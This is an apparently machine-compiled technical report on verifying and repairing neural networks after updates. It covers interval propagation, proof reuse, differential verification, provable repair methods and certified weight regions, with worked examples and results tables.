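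Chen and colleagues measured two changes in GPT-4's behaviour between March and June 2023. A well-known jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions, obtained direct answers to 78% of their sensitive questions in March and 31% in June. The share of opinion-survey questions that GPT-4 answered fell from 97.6% to 22.1%, so anyone using it to simulate survey answers lost most of them. OpenAI may have wanted the model to stop giving opinions, and the study does not show whether the same change caused both results.

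*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* more recently measured a similar side effect for unanswerable questions rather than harmful ones. Besides the filter that left the weights unchanged, the study tested ordinary fine-tuning on examples of when to decline. This raised correct abstention from 54.6% to 87.5%, but on 5,626 answerable questions the model lost 140 correct answers and corrected only 33 wrong ones. With another training method, the model lost 62 and corrected 41, so its accuracy on these questions fell by less than 0.4 percentage points.

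The number of correct answers lost also depended on the test. On a separate collection with 912 answerable questions, the ordinary fine-tuning lost four correct answers and corrected five wrong ones. An owner therefore can't assume that a low refusal rate on a public benchmark will hold for their own users' requests. Safety training may also have different effects from this fine-tuning, because harmful requests often resemble harmless ones more closely than unanswerable questions resemble answerable ones.

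## Formal verification after an update

Tests on stored prompts or images leave all other inputs unchecked. For small networks, engineers can sometimes prove that a property holds for every input in a set, but after an update they have to repeat the proof or show that enough of the original proof is still valid.

Engineers may want to prove that the new network meets its specification, which states what outputs are acceptable for a given set of inputs, or that its outputs stay within some distance of the old network's. Suppose a controller must always keep a steering angle between −10 and 10 degrees. If the old network steers to −8 degrees on some bend and the new one to 8, both meet the specification but differ by 16 degrees. If the old angle is 9.5 and the new one 10.5, they differ by only 1 degree, but the new network breaks the specification. Proving that the angles never differ by more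 than 1 degree guarantees that the new network meets the specification only if the old network's angles never go beyond 9 degrees.

### Interval propagation

Interval propagation is the simplest way to prove that a network meets a specification. The engineer gives each input a range, calculates a range for every unit in the next layer, and continues layer by layer to the output. Each range contains every value its unit can take, so if the final ranges contain only acceptable outputs, the specification holds.

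Cheng and Yan illustrate the calculation with part of a network that has two inputs:

n₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), n₂ = ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂), n₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

n₄ = ReLU(2n₁ + 2n₂ − n₃).

If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, x₁ − 2x₂ is at most 3, so n₁ has the range [0, 3]. n₂ has the same range, and n₃ has the range [0, 2]. With these ranges, n₄ is at most 2 × 3 + 2 × 3 − 0 = 12, so its range is [0, 12].

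The true maximum of n₄ is 6, not 12. The unit n₁ reaches 3 only at (1, −1), where n₂ is 0, and n₂ reaches 3 only at (−1, 1), where n₁ is 0. Interval propagation treats the units as if they varied independently, so it adds extreme values that cannot occur together. Such errors tend to accumulate from layer to layer, and in a deep network the final ranges may be too wide to prove anything.

Wide ranges can stop interval propagation from proving a true property, though they never lead it to prove a false one. If the specification required n₄ to stay below 10, interval propagation would fail to prove it. An exact method would succeed, for example by giving the equations to a solver that searches for an input with n₄ ≥ 10 and finds none. The solver has to consider two cases for every ReLU whose input can be positive or negative, so in the worst case each such unit doubles the work. Bosman, Liu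 and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* that even the common task of ruling out adversarial examples is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

### Reusing the old ranges

Because verification takes so much computation, Cheng and Yan look for parts of the old proof to reuse. They store a state abstraction for each layer (S₁ to Sₙ), such as a range of values for each unit. The old proof showed that the first layer maps every permitted input into S₁, each later layer maps every value in Sᵢ into Sᵢ₊₁, and Sₙ contains only acceptable outputs.

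Suppose a runtime monitor has flagged some unfamiliar inputs, and the engineer enlarges the input set to include them without changing the weights. Everything in the old proof after the first layer is still true, so the engineer only has to show that the larger input set ends up inside one of the stored sets.

In the example, widening both inputs to [−1, 1.1] raises the limits on n₁ and n₂ to 3.1, and interval propagation gives n₄ the range [0, 12.4]. This exceeds the stored range [0, 12], so interval propagation can't show that the old proof still applies. An exact check of the first two layers gives n₄ a maximum of 6.2, which is within the stored range. If the other units in the second layer also stay within their stored ranges, the rest of the old proof covers the new inputs.

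The old range was loose enough to leave plenty of room for the new inputs. The first layer's ranges had no room, because n₁ actually reaches 3.1 and its stored limit was 3. Cheng and Yan therefore check two layers together. If that check also fails, the engineer can calculate new ranges for later layers until the new ranges fit inside a stored set.

Another shortcut uses a Lipschitz constant, a number ℓ such that moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than ℓd. In Cheng and Yan's example, ℓ is 100, the network's two inputs originally lay in [1, 2], its outputs lay in [1, 8], and any output between −10 and 10 is safe. When each input range widens to [0.99, 2.01], every new point is within about 0.014 of the old set, which they round up to 0.02. The outputs can therefore move by at most 2, to between −1 and 10, so the network is still safe. If the ranges widened by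 0.1 on each side instead, the bound on the movement would be about 14, and the shortcut could not prove the network safe even if the outputs had barely changed.

If an update changes the weights, any step of the old proof may no longer hold. The engineer has to check, for every layer, that the new weights still map every value in Sᵢ into Sᵢ₊₁. These checks are independent, so several computers can run them at once.

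Suppose fine-tuning raises the weight on n₁ in the formula for n₄ from 2 to 2.05. The stored ranges allow n₁ and n₂ to both be 3, so a check of the second layer alone gives an upper limit of 12.15 for n₄ and fails. Checking both layers together, from the original inputs in [−1, 1], gives a maximum of 6 and succeeds. Larger blocks make the old proof easier to reuse, but each check takes longer. A failed check does not show that the new network is unsafe. The engineer can enlarge the stored set that failed and check whether a later stored set still contains the results. In the worst case, none does, and the engineer has to verify the whole network again.

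Cheng and Yan tested this on a one-tenth-scale vehicle that follows a track. Its network takes a camera image and outputs the next point to steer towards. Over four rounds of updates, checking a larger input set took between 0.16% and 5.27% of the original verification time. Checking changed weights took between 4.19% and 8.52% in three rounds and 37.52% in the other, where the original verification had been fast. The times for changed weights count only the slowest of the parallel checks, so the total computation was greater.

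The proofs left out the convolutional layers, which process the image first, because the available tools could not handle the whole network. For the remaining layers, the permitted inputs were the ranges of values that Cheng and Yan had recorded entering them, with some margin added. They also kept the convolutional layers fixed during fine-tuning so that the later layers would receive the same kind of input in every version. The proofs therefore do not establish that the vehicle responds sensibly to any particular set of camera images. All the checks succeeded, so the test also gives no idea of how often reuse fails.

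### Reusing the search

A complete verifier always proves a property or finds an input that violates it. Most complete verifiers use branch and bound, which divides a problem that is too hard into smaller ones. For the specification n₄ ≤ 10, with inputs in [−1, 1], the first attempt gives an upper bound of 12, which is too high to prove it. The verifier then splits the problem according to whether x₁ − 2x₂ is negative. If it is, n₁ is 0 and n₄ is at most 6. If it is not, n₂ can't exceed 1.5, so n₄ is at most 9. Both bounds are below 10, so the verifier has proved the specification with three calculations.

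With the weight of 2.05, the same split gives limits of 6 and 9.15. A verifier that saved the split could start with the two smaller problems instead of trying the whole set, which would fail again.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) builds on this idea with a tool called IVAN, which stores the old splits as a tree. IVAN measures how much each split improved the limits, using the smaller of the improvements in its two halves. It removes splits that helped little and, if the new network needs more splits, prioritises those that helped a lot. In the paper's small example, verifying the new network from scratch takes nine calculations. Starting from the end of the old tree takes five, and removing an unhelpful split first reduces this to three. A badly chosen tree can waste time but cannot produce a false proof, because the smaller problems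 together always cover the whole input set.

The researchers mainly tested IVAN on quantised networks, whose weights they had rounded to 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. They also tested it on networks with random changes to every weight. The properties to verify were that no alteration to an image within a small limit could change its label. The table shows IVAN's speedup over verification from scratch, so a figure below 1 means IVAN was slower.

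| Network | Units | 16-bit | 8-bit | Random 2% | Random 5% | Random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 512 | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 4,852 | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wider | 6,244 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, deeper | 6,756 | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

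IVAN sped up verification by an average of 2.4 times for quantised image classifiers and 3.8 times for aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units. It helped most with difficult proofs. In the best case, it reduced the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, but very easy proofs took slightly longer.

Quantisation makes a network smaller or faster and is not meant to change its answers. Ugare and colleagues argue that even the random 2% change alters a network more than fine-tuning usually does. If so, IVAN should also save time after fine-tuning, but they did not test an update that corrected mistakes. IVAN's speed advantage mostly disappeared with larger changes, and at 10% it was slower on four of the five networks.

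If an update changes only the last layer, an engineer can calculate beforehand how large a change the old tree will survive. Let b be the lowest limit that the old proof established for some quantity that must stay positive, such as the lead of one class score over another. Let η be the greatest length that the list of values entering the last layer can have, treated as a vector. The old tree then still works if

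size of the weight change ≤ b / (‖C‖ · η),

where the size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and ‖C‖ is √2 when the quantity is a difference between two scores. With b = 0.5 and η = 10, the change can be up to about 0.035. This certifies a whole set of possible weights at once, though only for the last layer.

IVAN also needs both versions to have the same architecture, because its tree splits on individual ReLU units. Retraining from scratch can keep the architecture, but a given unit would probably no longer compute the same feature, so the old splits would be little better than arbitrary ones.

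### When reuse saves little time

Two studies from 2026 suggest that stored proofs can be much less useful in some settings. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) studied templates, which are stored sets of ranges for one layer that guarantee the property. If the ranges for a new problem fit inside a template at that layer, the verifier can skip the later layers.

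The study concerns many problems about one network, such as whether changing various groups of pixels can alter an image's label, and not two versions of a network. But the calculation of when reuse pays is similar. If a network has L layers, the template is at layer k, a share ρ of problems fit inside it, and creating and checking templates adds a fraction c to the ordinary time, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 + c − ρ(L − k)/L).

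For a seven-layer network with a template at the third layer and 10% extra running time, verification is 1.23 times as fast as usual if half the problems fit the template, and 0.91 times as fast if none do.

A template has to be wide enough to contain many problems but narrow enough to prove the property. These requirements conflict because of ReLU. If a unit's input keeps the same sign across a set, ReLU either leaves every value unchanged or sets every value to zero, and the verifier loses no precision. If the input's range crosses zero, the verifier has to allow for both outcomes. A template that covers many problems must include the uncertain units of all of them, so it may be too imprecise to prove the property.

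Das and colleagues measured the existing way of using templates on networks with 1,400 to 8,448 units and 750,000 problems each. Verification ranged from 14% slower to 1.91 times faster. Templates worked best for networks trained with formal limits on the effect of an attack. For one MNIST network with ordinary adversarial training, only 0.5% of problems fitted the templates at the usual layers, and verification was slower. When the researchers' tool, FastCert, chose the layers, 88.7% fitted and verification was 1.17 times as fast.

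FastCert tries the templates on 200 sample problems per image and stops using them if they won't save enough time. Where templates didn't help, this reduced the average slowdown from 10.1% to 1.6%. After an update, an engineer could similarly try the old proof on a small sample of properties before relying on it for the rest.

Bosman and colleagues tested warm starts, in which a solver begins with information from an earlier problem. They ran the general-purpose solver SYMPHONY on three MNIST networks, with a limit of one hour per problem. When only the attacker's budget changed and the solver could prove both properties, a warm start was faster in 1,444 of 1,780 cases and slower in 23. When the network changed, it was faster in 54 of 133 cases and slower in 43. Average time still fell from 978 seconds to 350, mostly because the solver finished some problems that had previously reached the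 time limit.

The contrast fits the results from the model vehicle, where a larger input set was also easier to handle than changed weights. With new weights, SYMPHONY can keep its old search tree, but the limits it calculated may no longer be valid. However, the three networks were not versions of each other, so they had less in common than a network and its fine-tuned successor would. The baseline was also weak, as Bosman and colleagues acknowledge, because SYMPHONY lacks many techniques that specialised verifiers use. Ugare and colleagues tried warm starts in Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, and found no significant gain.

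Warm starts were slower in 116 of the 120 cases where the network could be fooled in both the old and the new problem, and average time rose from 142 seconds to 731. An engineer who suspects that an update has broken a property should therefore probably try an ordinary adversarial attack first, since one successful attack is enough to show that the property no longer holds.

### Bounding the difference between versions

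A proof that the new network meets its specification may reveal little about how much its behaviour has changed. Calculating a range for each version's output and subtracting one from the other often gives a useless estimate of that change.

Suppose that for an input x between 0 and 1, the old network outputs x and the new one outputs 1.1x. Their output ranges are [0, 1] and [0, 1.1]. Comparing only these ranges allows the new output to be anywhere from 1 below the old one to 1.1 above it, because this ignores that both networks receive the same x. For the same x, the difference is 1.1x − x = 0.1x, which lies between 0 and 0.1.

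Differential verification keeps track of this difference through every layer. Let x be the values entering a layer of the old network, d the amount by which the new network's values exceed them, and W, b and W′, b′ the old and new weights and biases. Before ReLU, the difference leaving the layer is

W′(x + d) + b′ − (Wx + b) = W′d + (W′ − W)x + (b′ − b).

The term W′d passes on the difference from earlier layers, and the other terms come from the changes in this layer. After light fine-tuning, W′ − W is small, so each layer adds little. ReLU never makes a difference larger. If the new value is higher by 0.1 before ReLU, it is higher by between 0 and 0.1 afterwards.

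In Cheng and Yan's example, changing the weight on n₁ from 2 to 2.05 raises the input to n₄ by 0.05n₁, which is between 0 and 0.15, so n₄ rises by at most 0.15. Comparing only n₄'s ranges before and after the change, [0, 12] and [0, 12.15], would have allowed a fall of up to 12. Differences can still grow in later layers with large weights, so the limits become looser in deep networks.

*ReluDiff* (2020) introduced this approach using intervals. The alternative was to join both versions into one larger network that outputs their difference, and give that network to an ordinary verifier. The researchers compared ReluDiff with two such verifiers, allowing 30 minutes for each problem. According to Ugare and colleagues, ReluDiff divides the input set into smaller pieces when it needs more precision, and a later version of the method scales better. They point out that dividing the input set works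 poorly for images, which may have thousands of input values.

More recent methods replace intervals with zonotopes. A zonotope represents each unit's value as a centre plus multiples of shared variables, each between −1 and 1. Because the variables are shared, contributions from the same input can cancel. If a ReLU's input z ranges from −3 to 3, the verifier replaces ReLU(z) with 0.5z + 0.75 + 0.75e, where e is a new variable representing the approximation error. In the original example, this gives n₄ an upper limit of 8, compared with 12 from intervals and a true maximum of 6.

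Teuber and colleagues extended zonotopes to pairs of networks in *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024). Their tool, VeryDiff, calculates one zonotope for the old network, one for the new network and one for the difference between them. All three use the same variables, which preserves the link between the networks' shared input and their outputs. The two networks must have the same structure (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, 2026). Like IVAN, VeryDiff would probably be ineffective after retraining from scratch, because the difference between the networks would be large from the first layer onwards.

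### Which differences matter

Equivalence between two versions can mean several things:

- **ε-equivalence:** for every input in the set, no output of the new network differs from the old one by more than ε.
- **Top-1 equivalence:** for every input in the set, both networks choose the same class.
- **Confidence-restricted equivalence:** both networks choose the same class for every input to which the old network gives its chosen class a probability of at least δ.

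ε-equivalence suits a controller, whose output is a quantity such as an angle. For a classifier, a limit on the scores is useful only when compared with the lead of the winning class. If no score changes by more than ε, the winning score can fall by ε while a rival rises by ε. The label is therefore safe if the old lead was more than 2ε.

Top-1 equivalence is closer to what most owners of classifiers want, but it is very hard to satisfy over a large set of inputs. If the set includes part of the old decision boundary, even a tiny update will usually move that boundary and change the predicted labels of nearby inputs, so the proof fails.

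Near a decision boundary, no limit above zero on the difference between versions can guarantee the same label. Requiring agreement only on confident answers avoids this problem. If the old network gives its chosen class a probability of at least δ, every other class has at most 1 − δ, so by the softmax formula the winning score leads every other score by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)). For δ = 0.9 this lead is about 2.2, so no confident label can change as long as each score moves by less than about 1.1. Limiting how far the scores move is therefore enough to prove this kind of equivalence.

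On MNIST, tracking the difference between the two networks let VeryDiff prove ε-equivalence over larger sets of inputs. It also helped with confidence-restricted equivalence on two groups of test problems, but it slowed down proofs of Top-1 equivalence.

Such tools can still handle only networks that are tiny compared with BERT. Athavale and colleagues adapted VeryDiff to a related problem, comparing two slightly different inputs to one network. They verified networks with a layer of 500 ReLU units or six layers of 50, and with up to 561 inputs. This is rapid progress, since the previous best tool for that problem had reached 15 ReLU units.

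Athavale and colleagues also found that protecting every confident answer could be too strict. They propose requiring agreement only when both answers are confident, which makes sense if a person reviews the uncertain ones. Applied to updates, this weaker rule would let the new version replace a confident correct answer with an uncertain wrong one, so an owner whose system acts on every answer automatically should use the stricter rule.

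Either way, the proof doesn't cover inputs on which the old network was unsure, where negative flips seem to be more common. The old network can also be confident and wrong, so the proof may require the new version to repeat some of those mistakes.

### Updates that have to change behaviour

An update that corrects a fault cannot be equivalent to the old version everywhere. In the two-weight model from the start of the report, the score changed from 0.5x₁ − x₂ to 0.8x₁ − 0.7x₂ to turn the answer at (1, 1) from "no" to "yes". The old score there was −0.5, so any successful update had to raise it by more than 0.5. A proof that the two versions were ε-equivalent on a set containing (1, 1), with ε below 0.5, would have shown that the update had failed.

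The engineer can instead set different requirements for different parts of the input set. Near the fault, the new version should meet a specification of the corrected behaviour. Where the old answers are known to be right, it should give the same answers. For example, suppose the right answer is "no" whenever x₁ is between 0 and 0.2 and x₂ is between 0.8 and 1. The new score in that region is at most 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.7 × 0.8 = −0.4, so every answer there is still "no".

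The same check would reveal the regression at (1, 0.6). If x₁ is between 0.9 and 1 and x₂ is between 0.6 and 0.7, the old score is at most −0.1 and the new one is at least 0.23. So the answer has changed from "no" to "yes" for every input in this region, including many that no regression set is likely to contain.

A limit on the difference can also show that errors are possible in only one direction. The new score minus the old one is 0.3x₁ + 0.3x₂, which is never negative when both inputs are between 0 and 1, so no "yes" in that region can become a "no". If "yes" means that a physicist must review a treatment plan, the update has not removed any reviews there, though it may have added unnecessary ones. For many safety systems, this one-way guarantee may be more useful than a small ε that applies in both directions.

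The hard part is describing the regions. An engineer can write limits for a dose or an aircraft's speed as ranges, but has no practical way to write "every picture of a stopped school bus" as ranges of pixel values. For images, engineers therefore usually settle for small neighbourhoods around stored examples. They can prove that the new version keeps the right answer throughout each neighbourhood, but must rely on testing for images outside these neighbourhoods.

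## Changing a network under guarantees about what stays the same

A proof attempted after an update can fail, and the engineer then has to change the network and try again. Some methods avoid this by building the requirement into the change. Repair methods start from a known fault and look for weights that correct it while leaving other specified answers unchanged. Other methods work before anyone knows what the next update will be. They certify that a region of weights meets the requirement, then confine later training to that region.

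### Solving for the weights of one layer

Solving for the weights that give certain outputs for certain inputs is very hard in a ReLU network, because each weight affects how strongly a unit responds and also helps determine which inputs switch the unit on. As a weight changes, the output for a given input follows a straight line until some unit switches on or off, and then the line bends.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, remove the bends by using two copies of the network. The frozen copy keeps the old weights and determines which units are on. The editable copy computes the output, but with the frozen copy's on-off pattern instead of its own. If the engineer changes only one layer of the editable copy, the output for an input x is exactly

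N′(x) = N(x) + JₓΔ,

where Δ lists the weight changes and Jₓ lists how fast the output moves with each of them. Requirements such as "this class score must exceed that one" become linear inequalities in Δ. A linear-programming solver, which is standard software for such problems, then finds the smallest Δ that satisfies them all.

In their worked example, a small network outputs −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. The new outputs should lie between −1 and −0.8 at the lower input, and between −0.2 and 0 at the higher one. With Δ₂ and Δ₃ as changes to two weights and Δ₄ as a change to a bias, the conditions are

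−1 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂ ≤ −0.8,

−0.2 ≤ −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≤ 0.

The solution with the smallest total change is Δ₂ = 0.6, Δ₃ ≈ 1.13 and Δ₄ = 0. It gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2, which only just meet the requirements.

The same solution moves the output at x = 0.9 from −0.9 to −1.44, because that input is not on the list. An engineer can protect a correct answer by adding it to the list, but the list may then have no solution. For example, keeping the output at x = 0.9 above −1 would require Δ₂ to be at most 0.11, but the correction at x = 0.5 requires it to be at least 0.6.

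The solver detects such conflicts. If it returns a repair, the new network meets every listed requirement, and no smaller change to that layer would do so. If it finds none, no change to that layer alone can work in a network of this two-copy kind, though changing another layer, or several layers together, might. When fine-tuning fails, an engineer can't tell whether the task is impossible or the settings were wrong.

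The two-copy design roughly doubles the computation in service, because both copies have to run. Its output can also jump where the frozen copy switches a unit on, which doesn't happen in an ordinary ReLU network. In the example, the output is about −1.6 just below x = 1 and about −0.47 just above it. A jump matters little in a classifier but could matter a great deal in a steering controller.

Sotoudeh and Thakur extend the method from single inputs to regions. Between the points where units switch, the output is also a linear function of the input, so if it stays within limits at the corners of each linear piece, it does so throughout the region. To constrain the output for every input from 0.5 to 1.5 in the example, the solver has to check only the two ends and the switching point at 1, which it checks from both sides. The number of corners can grow very quickly with the number of input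 dimensions, and the experiments used only lines and flat two-dimensional slices.

### What happens to unlisted inputs

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested single-input repair on SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters that they had cut down to nine classes. It correctly classified 93.6% of ordinary photographs, but only 18.6% of 752 photographs from a collection that modern networks often misclassify. When all 752 had to be classified correctly, the solver found a repair in seven of the ten layers, proved that none existed in two, and ran out of time on the remaining one.

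The best of these repairs corrected all 752 photographs but reduced accuracy on about 500 ordinary ones by 5.3 percentage points, so at least 26 or so of those were negative flips. Fine-tuning until all 752 were right reduced accuracy by 13.4 or 15.4 points, depending on the settings, and took between one and three hours, while the repair took eight and a half minutes. The comparison slightly favours the repair, because the researchers chose the best layer by its accuracy on the same ordinary photographs. Repairs to early layers reduced accuracy much more, so the smallest change in the weights does not necessarily produce the smallest change in behaviour.

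A second test used handwritten digits. Each requirement was a line of images from a clear digit to the same digit in fog, and the network had to classify every image on the line correctly. The table shows the results for 100 such lines. The original network correctly classified 96.5% of clear digits and 19.5% of foggy ones.

| Method | Accuracy lost, clear digits | Accuracy gained, other foggy digits | Time |
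|---|---|---|---|
| Provable repair, second layer | 2.4 points | 42.9 points | 11 minutes |
| Provable repair, third layer | 5.9 points | 46.0 points | 18 seconds |
| Fine-tuning, larger steps | 31.4 points | 37.7 points | 3 seconds |
| Fine-tuning, smaller steps | 3.2 points | 60.0 points | 2 seconds |

Fine-tuning with well-chosen settings did best on foggy digits outside the list and lost only slightly more accuracy on clear digits than the better repair. But it gave no guarantee about the lines, and with badly chosen settings it nearly ruined the network. The smaller-step fine-tuning looks like the better choice for an owner who mainly wants better performance in fog. Provable repair makes more sense when the network must not get the listed cases wrong.

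Aircraft collision avoidance has requirements of that kind. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired a network with 13,350 parameters from ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise an aircraft whether and how to turn. They corrected the network on ten flat slices of the region where it broke a safety rule, and proved that the repaired network obeys the rule on those slices. The repair caused no errors on 5,466 test points that the original network had classified correctly, while fine-tuning caused errors on 650 of them. But the rule covers a five-dimensional region, and the repaired network still broke it at 290 of 5,466 other points where the original had failed.

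### Repair from samples

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023) give up proof for speed in *Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation*. Their tool, BIRDNN, samples the region where the network breaks a rule, sorts the samples into good and bad, and then repairs the network in one of two ways.

In the retraining version, the program gives every bad sample a new label. It averages the good outputs closest to the sample's bad output and uses the average if it satisfies the rule. Otherwise, it uses the single closest good output. It then trains the network on the relabelled samples together with ordinary data.

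The other version edits the ten units whose values differ most between good and bad samples. It searches for better weights for these units using particle swarm optimisation, which repeatedly adjusts a group of candidate settings, drawing each towards the best ones found so far.

On three ACAS Xu networks, the editing version corrected all the bad test samples without breaking any good ones, in about 17 seconds per network. CARE, an earlier tool that locates faulty units by causal analysis, took 198 to 370 seconds. The retraining version took 1 to 175 seconds, and each network then classified all 5,000 test samples correctly. Veritex, which calculates the exact set of unsafe outputs, took 5 seconds on the easiest network and more than three hours on the hardest.

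Liang and colleagues describe their guarantee as "probably approximated correct". If a share q of samples was good beforehand, the repair breaks a share v of those and corrects a share u of the bad ones, then a random sample obeys the rule afterwards with probability

q(1 − v) + (1 − q)u.

With q = 0.9, v = 0.01 and u = 1, this is 99.1%. The result is an estimate from samples, so a small unsafe region between them could remain. Imitation also assumes that good behaviour on nearby inputs suits the bad case. If the rule only forbids turning towards another aircraft, a copied label could satisfy it without being the best advice.

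### An industrial attempt at repair without regressions

Nakagawa and colleagues used a similar search in their study at Fujitsu and found that banning every regression left almost no repairs. The network had 27 convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and it sorted car images into seven classes. The team divided 10,186 images into sets for training, validation, repair and testing.

The tool NeuRecoverLite first looks for weights that strongly affect the failed images but not the ones already classified correctly. It then searches for new values for those weights, using a score that rises with the share of failed images repaired and with α times the share of sampled correct images that stay correct. An optional rule sets the score to zero if any of the sampled correct images becomes misclassified.

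The team tried to repair three kinds of fault: errors on partly hidden cars, errors on front or back views of cars, and errors on those same views after they had become much more common. They tried 66 combinations of settings and ran each ten times. For partly hidden cars, they could keep overall accuracy from falling but could not avoid causing errors on images the network had previously got right. For front and back views, they avoided both problems and slightly improved accuracy. The improvement was even smaller when those views had become more common. Nakagawa and colleagues suspect that partly hidden cars were harder because a car can be covered in so many ways.

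Contrary to what an engineer might expect, checking 1,000 correct images during the search instead of 500 led to more regressions. The researchers attribute this to the score, which counts regressions as a share of the images checked. With α = 6, one broken image lowers the score by 0.012 when 500 images are checked, but by only 0.006 when 1,000 are. An engineer who enlarges the protected set should therefore raise α in proportion, or limit the number of broken images instead of their share.

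The tests without regressions are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers adjusted the settings by hand to find repairs without regressions and highlight the cases with the fewest regressions on the test images. Some of those cases may have had few regressions by chance. The score also gives every repair equal weight, so the search favours faults that are easy to correct or have many similar cases. The update could therefore leave a rare fault uncorrected, even if that fault was the reason for the update.

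### Repairing a controller without losing its proofs

Controllers need a different kind of list, because a vehicle's success usually depends on its whole path from a starting position rather than on a single output. In *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) divide the possible starting positions into small regions and check which lead to success.

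The researchers test each region in two ways. A verifier tries to prove that the vehicle succeeds from every point in the region, and the researchers simulate 100 starting points there. They protect the regions where the proof succeeds and try to repair those where at least one simulation fails. The method leaves regions with neither a proof nor a known failure out of both groups.

To search for new weights, the program repeatedly adds a little random noise to all the old ones. It scores each attempt by

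average margin in the region under repair + λ · average log margin in the protected regions,

where the margin is how far a path stays inside its requirement. The logarithm discourages the search from using up a small margin. Halving a margin from 2 metres to 1 lowers the logarithm by 0.69, and so does halving it from 2 centimetres to 1. The program accepts improvements and sometimes accepts a slightly worse score, which helps it escape dead ends, a technique called simulated annealing. But it always rejects an attempt that makes any simulated path from a protected region fail. Once it has repaired a region, it protects that one too.

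One test used a simulated underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds. The other, mountain car, is a standard exercise in which a car has to climb out of a valley to the top of a hill within 110 seconds. Both controllers were small, with two hidden layers of 32 and 16 units respectively. The figures in the table are numbers of starting regions.

| Controller | Success proved | No proof, no failure found | Failure found | Proofs lost | Failing regions repaired |
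|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle, before | 141 | 963 | 896 | – | – |
| Unprotected search | 132 | 1,702 | 166 | 9 | 730 |
| Protected search | 173 | 1,661 | 166 | 0 | 730 |
| Mountain car, before | 366 | 11 | 523 | – | – |
| Unprotected search | 485 | 52 | 363 | 29 | 189 |
| Protected search | 469 | 21 | 410 | 0 | 123 |

The protected search kept every proof in both tests. It repaired 81.4% of the failing regions for the underwater vehicle and 23.5% for mountain car. Protection did not reduce the number of repairs for the underwater vehicle, but it reduced the number for mountain car by 66.

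"Repaired" means only that none of the 100 simulations failed. The search repaired 730 regions for the underwater vehicle, but the number with a proof rose by 32. The unprotected search lost nine proofs for the underwater vehicle, but the totals imply that no simulation failed in those regions, so the controller may still have worked there. For mountain car, at least 18 of the 29 regions that lost their proofs contained a failure.

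The totals also show a drawback of the protected search that the headline figures omit. For mountain car, 400 of the original 523 failing regions still failed after the repair, but the table lists 410 failing regions in total. Since no region with a proof lost it, the other ten must come from the 11 regions that had neither a proof nor a known failure, so the repair apparently introduced failures in almost all of them. An owner should therefore protect regions that appear sound but have no proof, as well as those with one. The researchers note that users can choose what to protect.

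The guarantee comes from running the verifier again at the end, because the search checks only simulated paths. If a protected region failed this verification, the engineer would have to repeat the repair with more simulations or a larger λ, though this did not happen in either test. The program does not call the verifier during the search because verification is slow, taking about four minutes per region for the underwater vehicle and 33 for mountain car. The proofs assume that the equations for the vehicle's motion are right. The journal version, *Repairing Neural Network-based Control Policies with Safety Preservation* (2025), gives the same repair rates. It adds comparisons with reinforcement learning, supervised repair and a method that overrides unsafe actions, and reports that the protected search achieved larger margins.

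### Certifying weights before the update is known

Each of these repairs starts from a particular fault. An owner who expects many updates might instead want to know in advance how far the weights can move without breaking correct behaviour. Suppose a model with one weight, w, computes the score wx − 1 for an input x and answers "yes" if the score is positive. Currently w = 1. The answer must be "yes" at x = 2, so 2w − 1 > 0 and w must be above 0.5. It must be "no" at x = 0.4, so 0.4w − 1 < 0 and w must be below 2.5.

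The owner certifies the range from 0.6 to 2.4, which leaves some room at both ends. Months later, an engineer trains the model on new data and gets w = 3, which would change the answer at x = 0.4 to "yes". Moving w back to 2.4, the nearest certified value, keeps both old answers right without another test. But it may also defeat the purpose of the update. If the engineer wanted "yes" at x = 0.35, w = 3 gives a score of 0.05, which is a "yes", but w = 2.4 gives −0.16, which is a "no".

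Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues extend this idea to whole networks. They define a locally invariant domain as a connected set T of weight settings that contains the current one and satisfies

average of φ(θ′, x, y) ≤ δ for every θ′ in T.

Here φ measures how badly the network with weights θ′ does on input x with label y, for example 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The average is over all inputs the old task could produce, and δ is the largest acceptable average. The condition does not depend on the new data or the training method, so it holds even if somebody has tampered with the new data, provided that the final weights lie in T.

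A set containing only the current weights meets the definition but rules out every update, so the researchers look for the largest set they can certify. Searching over sets of every shape is infeasible, so they use boxes, which give each weight its own range. A box can leave out many acceptable settings. Suppose the current weights are (1, 1) and the only requirement is that their sum stay between 1.8 and 2.2. The largest box around (1, 1) lets each weight move by only 0.1, so it excludes (0.5, 1.5), even though that setting meets the requirement.

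To check a box, the program applies interval propagation to ranges of weights, with each input fixed. In the one-weight model, the range from 0.6 to 2.4 gives scores between 0.2 and 3.8 at x = 2, and between −0.76 and −0.04 at x = 0.4. For a classifier, the program counts an answer as correct only if the lowest possible score of the right class is higher than the highest possible score of every other class. The resulting accuracy is a lower limit on the accuracy of every weight setting in the box.

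The program enlarges the box by maximising

size of T + λ · (δ − worst-case average of φ).

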